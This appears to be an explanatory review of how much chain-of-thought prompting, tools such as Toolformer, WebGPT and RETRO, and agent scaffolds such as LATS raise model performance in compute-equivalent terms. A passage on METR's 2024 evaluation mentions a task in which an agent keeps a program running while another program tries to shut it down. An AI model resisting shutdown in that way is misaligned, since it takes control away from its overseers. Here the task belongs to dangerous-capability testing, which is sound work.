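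A chain of thought also helps only if the model is good enough to write useful steps. In Wei and colleagues' tests, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with a chain of thought, because they produced fluent but illogical reasoning or never reached an answer. Easy problems leave little room for improvement. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step arithmetic both with and without a chain of thought.

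### The gains on PaLM

Davidson and colleagues based their main estimates on Google's PaLM models. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 62-billion-parameter model beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a set of simpler word problems, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 9. The same comparison also gives about 9 on Sports, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The highest estimate, a gain above 67, comes from a toy task of joining the last letters of the words in a name. The 8-billion-parameter model scored more than 18% with chain of thought, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 7.6% without it. These gains are all in addition to those from few-shot prompting, because the models without chain of thought also saw solved examples, but without the intermediate steps.

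They are also lower bounds, and because PaLM comes in only three sizes, the bound for the 62-billion-parameter version can't exceed 9. A straight line through the plain scores of the two larger versions gives a rough point estimate.

| Benchmark | 62B, plain | 62B, with steps | 540B, plain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (plausibility) | 72.1 | 93.6 | 80.5 | about 250 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | about 200 |
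| MAWPS (simpler word problems) | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | about 10 |
| Date (working out dates) | 29.8 | 44.7 | 49.0 | about 5 |
| StrategyQA (indirect yes/no questions) | 58.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 | about 3 |
| ASDiv (varied word problems) | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | about 1.7 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 65.4 | 68.1 | 78.1 | about 1.6 |
| SVAMP (reworded word problems) | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | about 0.9 |

The two largest estimates extrapolate far beyond any model Google had trained, so they show little more than that plain PaLM improved slowly with size on those tests. The MAWPS estimate is more reliable, but the 62-billion-parameter version won there by only about one point. LaMDA's MAWPS score ranged from 53.9% to 60.9% when Wei and colleagues gave it examples written by other people or taken from another source, so a different set of examples could easily have reversed the PaLM result.

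The survey estimates that chain-of-thought prompting uses up to 10 times as much inference compute as a direct answer, because the chains of thought in the example prompts were up to 10 times as long as the answers.

### A second, much lower estimate

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain again, using accuracy charts that Lanham and colleagues published for a family of Anthropic models. They drew a line through the scores without a chain of thought at 52 and 175 billion parameters, then found where the 52-billion-parameter model's score with a chain of thought would fall on that line.

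| Benchmark | Gain at 52B | 175B, plain (%) | 175B, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 2 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1.5 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.4 | 96 | 96 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 | 59 | 63 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.3 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 1.2 | 68 | 71 |
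| AQuA (algebra) | 0.05 | 28 | 43 |

The AQuA figure is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse on AQuA than the 52-billion one, so the line relating score to compute slopes downward, and a better score corresponds to less compute. Taken literally, 0.05 means that chain of thought was as harmful as cutting training compute to a twentieth, even though it raised the score. At 175 billion parameters it added 15 points, more than on any other benchmark in the table. By contrast, HellaSwag shows the highest gain at 52 billion parameters, but at 175 billion chain of thought lowered the score by about 5 points.

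Davidson and colleagues offer two reasons why the other seven figures are so far below those for PaLM. One is that Google undertrained its larger PaLM models, which makes any enhancement look better than it is. Google trained every size on the same 780 billion tokens, which is nearly 13 tokens per parameter for the 62-billion-parameter version but only 1.4 for the largest. Davidson and colleagues expect the Anthropic models to be less undertrained because they are more recent. The other reason is that, apart from AQuA, the benchmarks involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

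The choice of tasks probably matters more. The estimates for PaLM run from about 0.9 to about 250 although they all come from the same two models, so undertraining alone can't explain the spread. On CSQA and StrategyQA, which are closer to the tests Lanham and colleagues used, PaLM's gains are about 1.6 and 3, not far from the Anthropic figures. Lanham and colleagues also found that the written steps changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three science tests (the two ARC tests and OpenBookQA), against more than 60% on AQuA. The model could already answer most of the science questions without written steps.

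The first reason also conflicts with an assumption behind the second estimate. To convert model sizes into compute, Davidson and colleagues assume that Anthropic trained both models on the same amount of text, which is how Google undertrained PaLM. If the text had grown in proportion to model size, the larger model would have used about 11 times as much compute as the smaller one, instead of 3.4 times. That would square each gain, changing the range from 1.2 to 2 to about 1.4 to 4.

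### What the instruction adds to newer models

Broader tests have since confirmed that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a chain of thought made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps correctly, which a dedicated solver program did better.

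*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight newer models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per condition. For ordinary models, a request to think step by step generally raised average accuracy a little. It also made answers more variable, so models sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Many recent models wrote out some reasoning without being asked, and the request had little effect on them.

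Reasoning models gained little or nothing from being asked to reason step by step, and Meincke and colleagues found that the request made them take 20 to 80% longer. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter article, reports improvements of 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and a decline for another model. If those improvements are in percentage points, they correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.8 on Denain's rough slope for GPQA Diamond.

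Wei and colleagues compared a model that wrote out its steps with one that answered directly. Newer models often write out their steps even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, because developers have trained them to. The baseline then already includes the enhancement, so the small gains from prompting these models don't show that written reasoning has stopped being useful. To measure what the steps are worth in such a model, researchers would have to stop it from writing them.

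Asking for steps can still raise or lower a score substantially. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at several levels of difficulty. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, most of the models with public weights lost between 14 and 27 points. Much of that loss occurred because the test required answers in JSON, a machine-readable format, within a token limit, and the written reasoning used up the tokens. The share of Mistral-7B's answers that were valid JSON fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

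## Calculators, code, search and retrieval

A tool gives a model information or computation from outside its weights and prompt, for example from a calculator, a search engine or a Python interpreter (a program that runs Python code). A language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a call in an agreed format, such as Calculator(400 / 1400). When the call is complete, a separate program pauses the model, runs the calculation and inserts the result, 0.29, into the model's context. The model then continues writing.

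To use a tool, the model has to format calls correctly, make them when they are worthwhile and use the results. Most of the work described below is about teaching it to do this, which usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The only training data written by hand was a few sample calls for each tool.

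1. A prompt containing the sample calls got GPT-J to insert possible calls into ordinary web text.
2. A program ran every call and recorded the result.
3. A filter kept only the calls that made the following text easier to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the same web text with the surviving calls left in.

The filter kept a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's loss on the next few tokens when it has seen the call and its result, and τ is a threshold set for each tool. L⁻ is the loss without that help: either with no call at all or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The result itself therefore has to be useful, and not just the wording of the call. Only the next five tokens count, and the nearest count most. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, a call that returned 6,853 km just before that figure lowered the loss by 2.08. In a medical text that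 read "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23, which did not help, and the call got a score of −0.02. The method is wasteful for some tools. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

Davidson and colleagues compare Toolformer with two larger models that had no tools, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT. They estimate that OPT took about 7 times as much training compute as GPT-J, and GPT-3 about 20 times as much. Toolformer beats GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, which gives a compute-equivalent gain above 20. On question answering it beats only OPT, which gives a gain above 7. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of GPT-J's training compute, not counting the compute spent on proposing and checking tool calls.

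| Test (% correct) | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | OPT 66B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 7.9 | 19.8 |
| WebQuestions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 |
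| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |
| Dateset (date arithmetic) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The three models come from different families, which matters here. OPT does about as well as plain GPT-J on the three question-answering tests despite its extra compute, so almost any improvement over GPT-J would have produced a lower bound of 7. A straight line from GPT-J to GPT-3 gives gains of about 10 on WebQuestions, 5 on Natural Questions and 2 on TriviaQA, and the last two are below the survey's supposed minimum.

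The gain above 20 on arithmetic clearly depends on a weak baseline. Schick and colleagues put no solved examples in the prompts, and GPT-3 does badly on word problems without them. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, and in Wei and colleagues' tests, with ordinary examples and no tools, it scored well above Toolformer on both ASDiv and MAWPS. That comparison isn't even, because Toolformer might also have done better with examples. Some of the improvement also came from Toolformer's training rather than the calculator, since it still scored twice as high as GPT-J on ASDiv with tool calls switched off.

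On the factual tests, Toolformer sent 98% of the questions to the question-answering system, a language model with a searchable store of text. The gain on these tests largely measures how well that system answers factual questions, and the survey's figures for the compute Toolformer uses don't include the system's compute.

Davidson and colleagues report no significant gain for only one tool, translation. The test gave the model an English paragraph and a question about it in one of six other languages. Calls to the translator raised the score in all six, but fine-tuning on web text had made the model worse at some of the languages. In Arabic, for example, fine-tuning lowered accuracy without the translator from 8.2% to 3.1%, and the translator raised it only to 3.7%. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 in five of the six languages, mostly because GPT-3 often failed to answer in English. Applying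 the lower-bound method mechanically would therefore have given a gain above 20 here too.

### WebGPT

Toolformer could make only one tool call per question and could not refine a search. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had already fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser over many steps. At each step, the model receives the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It replies with one command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After at most 100 actions, the model writes an answer from the passages it has quoted.

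GPT-3 could not do this unaided because it had not learned the commands. The researchers paid people to answer questions with the same browser and recorded 6,209 demonstrations. Each took about 15 minutes, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Training on the demonstrations used only about 0.01% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, according to Davidson and colleagues.

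The survey lists a gain above 13 for WebGPT and attributes it to fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, but the figure compares two ways of improving a model that already browses. Nakano and colleagues found that the score from a reward model rose by about 0.13 with each doubling of the number of demonstrations and by about 0.09 with each doubling of the model's size. Eight times as many demonstrations (three doublings) adds 0.39, and going from 13 to 175 billion parameters (about 3.75 doublings) adds 0.34. The extra demonstrations therefore help more than a 13-fold increase in size.

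The choice of an eightfold increase in demonstrations is arbitrary. On these slopes, each doubling of the demonstrations is worth about 2.7 times as much compute, so a fourfold increase would give a gain of about 7 and an eightfold increase about 20. Nakano and colleagues also describe the trend with model size as noisy. None of these numbers measures the gain from giving a browser to a model that lacks one.

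The other figure, a gain above 220, does compare models with and without browsing. On TruthfulQA, the smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters, gave more truthful answers than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But this WebGPT also used best-of-n, with four answers per question, so the figure combines the effects of browsing and answer selection. Selection can have a large effect, since at the largest size people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. The grading also differed, because people judged WebGPT's answers while GPT-3's were scored with an automated metric. As with InstructGPT, a large bound on TruthfulQA means little, because plain GPT-3 barely improves with size on that benchmark.

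An appendix to the WebGPT paper contains a much cleaner test. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on 256 TriviaQA questions, once with WebGPT's findings in the prompt and once without. Neither version used best-of-n. Accuracy was 69.5% with the findings and 58.7% without. On questions that shared neither wording nor answers with the training set, it was 52.4% with them and 39.0% without. They tested only one model size, so there is no curve from which to derive a compute-equivalent gain.

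### RETRO

A model can also use outside text without making a tool call. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which searches a database automatically after every 64-token chunk. It converts the chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content and finds the stored chunks with the most similar numbers. Each match comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. Extra layers in the model use the matches to predict the next chunk.

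Developers can add these layers to a finished model. Borgeaud and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the new ones, using 3% as many text sequences as in pretraining. By the survey's estimate, this takes less than 3.3% of pretraining compute. With retrieval switched off, the model performs exactly as it did before.

On C4, a collection of web pages, small models with retrieval predicted text better than much larger ones without it. Davidson and colleagues derive gains of 8 and 17 from two pairs of these models. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, every model with retrieval beat every model without it, so the gain is above 43, the largest size ratio in this family of models. The survey's ratios count the retrieval layers as part of each model's size. Without those layers, the ratios are about 10, 19 and 53.

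Retrieval made almost no difference on two other datasets, Curation Corpus and LAMBADA. In Curation Corpus, the model predicts the summary of a news article. The article is in the context and contains all the information needed for the summary, so a database has little to add. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from the rest of it.

RETRO's large gains could come partly from copying if its database contains the test text. Borgeaud and colleagues removed documents that closely matched test documents, and they removed Wikitext103's test articles from their copy of Wikipedia. Some overlap remained because other websites reproduce parts of Wikipedia. In a separate experiment with a small model trained on Wikitext103, retrieval from Wikipedia alone lowered perplexity from 22.96 to 18.97. Retrieval from the full database of 1.8 trillion tokens lowered it to 3.92,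 which they attribute partly to overlap that their filter missed.

To see how much this leakage mattered, Borgeaud and colleagues recalculated the results using only chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the closest match in the training data. RETRO still predicted these chunks better than the plain model did, as well as Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the database was built. They conclude that leakage explains only a "modest fraction" of the gains. That seems fair for the method as a whole, but the Wikitext103 figure is hard to trust because copying helped most there. Their summary, that retrieval is comparable to a tenfold increase in model size on some datasets, is a better guide.

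### Writing programs instead of sums

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the written steps in chain-of-thought prompts with short Python programs, a method that needs no training. For a question about a shopper who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes lines that define the money, the number of bagels and the price, then a formula for the money left. Unlike a calculator, which handles one sum at a time, a Python interpreter runs the whole program, and the program's output is the answer.

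Gao and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 65.6% of the GSM8K word problems with a chain of thought and 72.0% with programs. They also made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with a chain of thought, but only to 61.2% with programs. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of the 25 pairs of answers they compared between the original and harder versions, so the large numbers had mostly caused errors in arithmetic rather than logic.

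When Codex had to work out the result of its own program instead of running it in an interpreter, it solved only 23.2% of the GSM8K problems, so writing code without an interpreter is not enough. The model also has to write decent code. An early GPT-3 variant that was weak at programming did better with an ordinary chain of thought.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* and found an average improvement of around 12% over chain of thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. The survey gives no compute-equivalent gain for either method, and the Codex results are not enough to estimate one, because Gao and colleagues' main comparisons use a single Codex model whose training compute OpenAI has not published. PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 56.9% on GSM8K with chain of thought, but it belongs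 to a different model family.

### Reasoning models with and without code

Code tools can still help reasoning models, which already write long chains of thought. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reports that long reasoning works better with tools than without them, but that short reasoning with tools still does worse than long reasoning alone.

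Giving a model access to a tool can lower its accuracy. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models access to Python on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard competition problems, in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, even though it almost never called Python. The compute-equivalent gain from access alone was therefore below 1.

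Cheng and colleagues then trained the models to use Python. They first fine-tuned them on solutions in which a stronger model made many short Python calls, choosing problems where code had clearly helped the stronger model. Fine-tuning on these solutions alone badly damaged reasoning without tools. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and it often wrote programs anyway and made up their output. Mixing in solutions without code repaired much of the damage. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers but not tool use.

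They tested the resulting model, TRICE-30B, with and without Python. On three of the tests, they also report scores without tools for the largest Qwen3 reasoning model, which has 235 billion parameters. The smaller Qwen3 model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and the larger uses about 22 billion. If both were pretrained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 7 times as much pretraining compute. A line through the two models' scores then gives a rough estimate of how much compute Python is worth.

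| Benchmark (% correct) | Qwen3-30B, no tools | Qwen3-235B, no tools | TRICE-30B, no tools | TRICE-30B, Python | Gain from Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6 | 88.8 | 81.7 | 92.5 | about 5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 80.3 | about 8 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 82.5 | about 50 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.8 | not given | 89.2 | 99.2 | score difference only |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0 | not given | 0.0 | 16.7 | score difference only |

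Only the first two estimates deserve much confidence, and even those come from a slope based on two models. Python adds between 8 and 12 points on all three tests with an estimate. The estimate for BeyondAIME is so much larger because the bigger Qwen3 model is only 6 points better than the smaller one on that test. The comparison in each row is at least fair, because it uses the same weights with and without the tool. Comparing TRICE-30B with the original Qwen3-30B would include the effects of the training in Python's gain, and the training by itself raised scores without tools by 5 or 6 points on these tests.

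Cheng and colleagues also found that, in the problems TRICE-30B solved, it used Python more often to explore, by working out small cases to find a pattern or by searching through many combinations, than to do exact arithmetic. Its answers were shorter than those of the model without tools, since a few lines of code can replace pages of manual calculation. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes calculator-style calls from programs that carry out a whole algorithm, and traces many failures to models choosing the wrong one.

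### Tasks that no plain model can do

On some tasks, no amount of training compute would let a model without the tool match one that has it. The Dateset questions in the Toolformer paper include "What day of the week was it 30 days ago?" The answer depends on today's date, which the model can't have learned because its pretraining ended earlier. GPT-3 scored 0.8% and Toolformer 27.3%. The survey counts this as a compute-equivalent gain above 20, but a model trained with a million times as much compute as GPT-J would still have to guess the date. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not meaningful when no model without the enhancement can do the task.

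APEX 2025, a set of olympiad problems, is a less clear-cut case. Mathematics doesn't require outside information, so a large enough model might solve these problems without Python. But several of the plain models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored exactly zero, which leaves no trend from which to estimate the compute needed to match 16.7%. Generating more attempts without code may not close such gaps either. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) tested versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on AIME problems and found that reasoning with code did better than reasoning in text alone, even when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right.

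Large-number arithmetic falls in between, since plain models improve at it slowly as they get larger. A compute-equivalent gain can therefore be calculated, but it can be enormous even for a tool as simple as a calculator. On ASDiv, extending the line from GPT-J's score through GPT-3's up to Toolformer's gives a gain of more than four million, mainly because training a language model to do arithmetic is so inefficient.

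## Agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete tasks with many steps, such as repairing a faulty server, where each step depends on the result of the last. A scaffold usually needs no extra training, but it uses much more inference compute per task.

Most scaffolds run some version of this loop:

1. Act. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and the record so far. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run.
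2. Observe. The scaffold carries out the action and collects the output, which may be an error message.
3. Store. It adds the action and the output to the record, and shortens the record if it grows too long for the model.
4. Reflect. After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong.
5. Retry. The model tries again with that reflection in its prompt.

ReAct, a 2022 design that researchers often use as a baseline, consists of the first three steps. Reflexion, from 2023, adds the other two.

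Davidson and colleagues describe several agents of this kind, including one that plays Minecraft and one that plans chemistry experiments and runs them on laboratory robots. They give no compute-equivalent gain for these, because a model without a scaffold can't do such tasks at all. They estimate a gain for only one agent, LATS.

### LATS

ReAct follows a single sequence of actions. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, which searches a tree of possible actions instead. Each node holds the task plus the actions and observations so far. Because these are all text, the scaffold can usually return to an earlier point by pasting the earlier text back into the prompt. LATS repeats six operations until it succeeds or runs out of budget.

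1. Selection. The scaffold walks down the tree from the start and picks the most promising branch at each level.
2. Expansion. The model proposes several next actions, usually five, and the scaffold tries each one.
3. Evaluation. The model rates each new node. The scaffold combines this rating with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
4. Simulation. The scaffold continues from the best node until the attempt ends.
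5. Backpropagation. The outcome updates the value of every node along the path.
6. Reflection. If the attempt failed, the model writes an explanation, which goes into later prompts.

The selection rule comes from programs that play board games. For a node s, the scaffold calculates

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √( ln N(parent) / N(s) )

and picks the node with the highest result. V(s) is the node's average value so far, N counts visits, and w sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favors branches that have gone well. The second favors branches that the search has neglected.

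The survey's main figure comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Here each action is a complete program, so LATS skips the simulation step. The model writes a few of its own tests, and a program's value is the share of them it passes. After at most eight rounds of five programs, the scaffold submits the one with the highest value. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8% of the problems, while GPT-4 with a plain prompt solved 80.1%.

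OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so Davidson and colleagues rely on outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which give a compute-equivalent gain above 10. They estimate that the scaffold uses about 80 times as much inference compute as a single answer, because it runs for eight rounds, with five programs per round and two model calls per program, one to write it and one to reflect on it.

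In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran LATS and did not reproduce the result of the comparison. They used the June 2023 versions of both models and then newer ones, and recorded what OpenAI charged for the whole test.

| HumanEval (% solved) | Zhou and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues, June 2023 models | Kapoor and colleagues, newer models | Cost, newer models |
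|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.9 (chain of thought) | 75.2 | 73.9 | $0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 with LATS | 83.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 | $9.49 |
| GPT-4 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with LATS | 92.7 | 83.5 | 88.0 | $134.50 |
| GPT-4 with simple retries | not tested | 90.6 | 93.2 | $2.45 |

In both sets of runs, plain GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 with LATS by about nine points, so these results don't support the lower bound of 10. If GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, a line between the two plain models' scores gives a compute-equivalent gain for GPT-3.5 of about 1.6 with the June 2023 versions and 2.6 with the newer ones. GPT-4 scored slightly lower with LATS than without it, so its gain was below 1. GPT-3.5 with LATS also cost about five times as much to run as the newer plain GPT-4.

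The retry scaffold in the last row runs each program on the problem's example tests and, if one fails, asks the model again, up to five times, gradually increasing the randomness. It uses no tree search or reflection, but it beat LATS at less than a fiftieth of the cost. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that planning and reflection improve code generation, although they might help on harder programming tasks.

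### About 400 on HotpotQA

The survey's other estimate for LATS comes from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly with ReAct and 71% with the best version of LATS, a difference of 39 points. To convert this into compute, Davidson and colleagues took scores from a different paper, by Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, where GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompts. If 15 points correspond to ten times the compute, then

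CEG = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because the line has only two points. The estimate also depends on the prompt. *FireAct* reports scores for the same two models using ReAct, the baseline LATS is meant to improve on. With ReAct, GPT-4 leads by only 10.6 points (42.0 against 31.4), and the same calculation gives a gain of about 4,800. With chain-of-thought prompts, the lead is 17 points and the gain is about 200. Zhou and colleagues tested only 100 questions, so five more or fewer correct answers would change the survey's estimate by a factor of about two.

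Unlike a plain model, the agent also received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right, and it could make up to 50 attempts. Such feedback is realistic for a program that has to pass tests, but someone who asks a factual question usually can't provide it.

But extra attempts don't explain the whole improvement. ReAct reached 42% with 250 attempts, while LATS reached 63% with a comparable number of samples and the same style of prompt. On the survey's slope, the remaining 21 points would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 25. Most of that seems to come from the model's ratings of its own partial attempts. LATS scored 37% without those ratings, compared with 58% without reflection. So the search itself was useful on HotpotQA, whereas the HumanEval reruns don't show that it was useful there.

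### Tree of Thoughts and Parsel

The survey describes two other search scaffolds but says there is not enough data to measure their gains. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) had the model search over reasoning steps instead of actions. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The model proposes first steps, then rates each resulting set of numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold keeps the five best sets and repeats the process for the next step. GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the games with a plain prompt, 4% with a chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts.

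As with InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, this improvement has no sensible equivalent in training compute, because the plain models barely differ. GPT-3.5 solved 6% of the games, so moving to GPT-4 added only 1.3 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.3 points, adding the extra 67 points would take an increase by a factor of about 10⁵¹. The lower-bound method can still be used. GPT-3.5 with Tree of Thoughts solved 19%, more than plain GPT-4, so the gain is above 10 under the same assumption the survey made for LATS.

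Tree of Thoughts produced smaller gains on more ordinary tests. GPT-4 solved 86% of a sample of GSM8K word problems with a chain of thought and 90% with Tree of Thoughts. On StrategyQA, the scores were 82% and 83%. In the Game of 24, the search generated about 5,500 tokens per game, roughly 80 times as many as a single chain of thought.

*Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is a scaffold for programming. The model breaks a problem into functions described in plain language, then writes several versions of each function. The scaffold tries combinations of these versions until one passes the tests. Sixteen versions of each of three functions can form 4,096 different programs, so a few samples give the scaffold many candidates. Parsel solved 25.5% of competition problems from the APPS benchmark, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier result from sampling whole programs.

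Zelikman and colleagues compared Parsel with other ways of using existing models but did not test plain models of several sizes on the same problems, so there is no curve of performance against model size to compare the 25.5% with. Their HumanEval results show how much the choice of baseline matters. GPT-4 went from 67% to 85% with Parsel, but it reached 81% without Parsel when it wrote 32 complete programs and the researchers picked one using the same generated tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing and selection, and only about four points came from splitting the problem into functions.

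### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, published an experiment that separated the effect of a company's post-training from that of the scaffold. METR wanted to know how much more dangerous a model could become after a safety evaluation if someone made a modest effort to improve it.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. Some came from public benchmarks, including GPQA and GAIA (a set of questions for a general assistant that can browse the web and read files). In others, the agent had to repair a server, copy a game it could only reach through a web service, or keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Questions and reasoning problems made up about 60% of the total weight. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents.

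METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first was a short prompt and a loop with two tools, one for running Python code and one for running system commands. The second used OpenAI's own format for chat messages and tool calls. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. The fourth generated eight possible actions at every step and carried out the one a reward model rated highest. METR had trained this model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had stopped rising.

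| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), all tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training, which includes instruction tuning, made a far larger difference than METR's own work on tools, prompts and the reward model. METR found the effect of OpenAI's post-training comparable to that of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most complex scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic loop with the same model.

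METR did not convert these results into training compute. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, as the survey assumes, OpenAI's post-training was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute on these tasks. On the same scale, 8 points correspond to a factor of about 2, and the uncertainty easily includes 1, which would mean no gain. These figures are rough because GPT-3.5 Turbo had its own post-training and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real compute ratio.

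METR may have overestimated the gap between the base model and the tuned one, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It also left out some task families on which an earlier agent had scored zero, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and did not try several obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations, so a determined group with access to the weights might have gained more than 8 points. METR couldn't test LATS or Reflexion, because both need feedback on several submissions and METR's tasks allow only one.

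### Newer scaffolds

By 2026, companies were selling elaborate scaffolds for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR compared them with its two default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete about half the time. Triframe prompts the model for advice before each step, generates several possible actions and has the model rate them.

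METR resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly what chance would give. With OpenAI's GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

Part of the explanation may be that people normally supervise these products as they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also used the general GPT-5 rather than a version that OpenAI had trained for Codex. Every agent in the comparison had a scaffold, so the result means that the additional engineering in Claude Code and Codex added little to a competent simple loop on METR's tasks, not that scaffolds are worthless.

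Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They analyzed data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports agents' accuracy and cost on a range of benchmarks. Many of the models were tested with both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialized scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After controlling for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model did.

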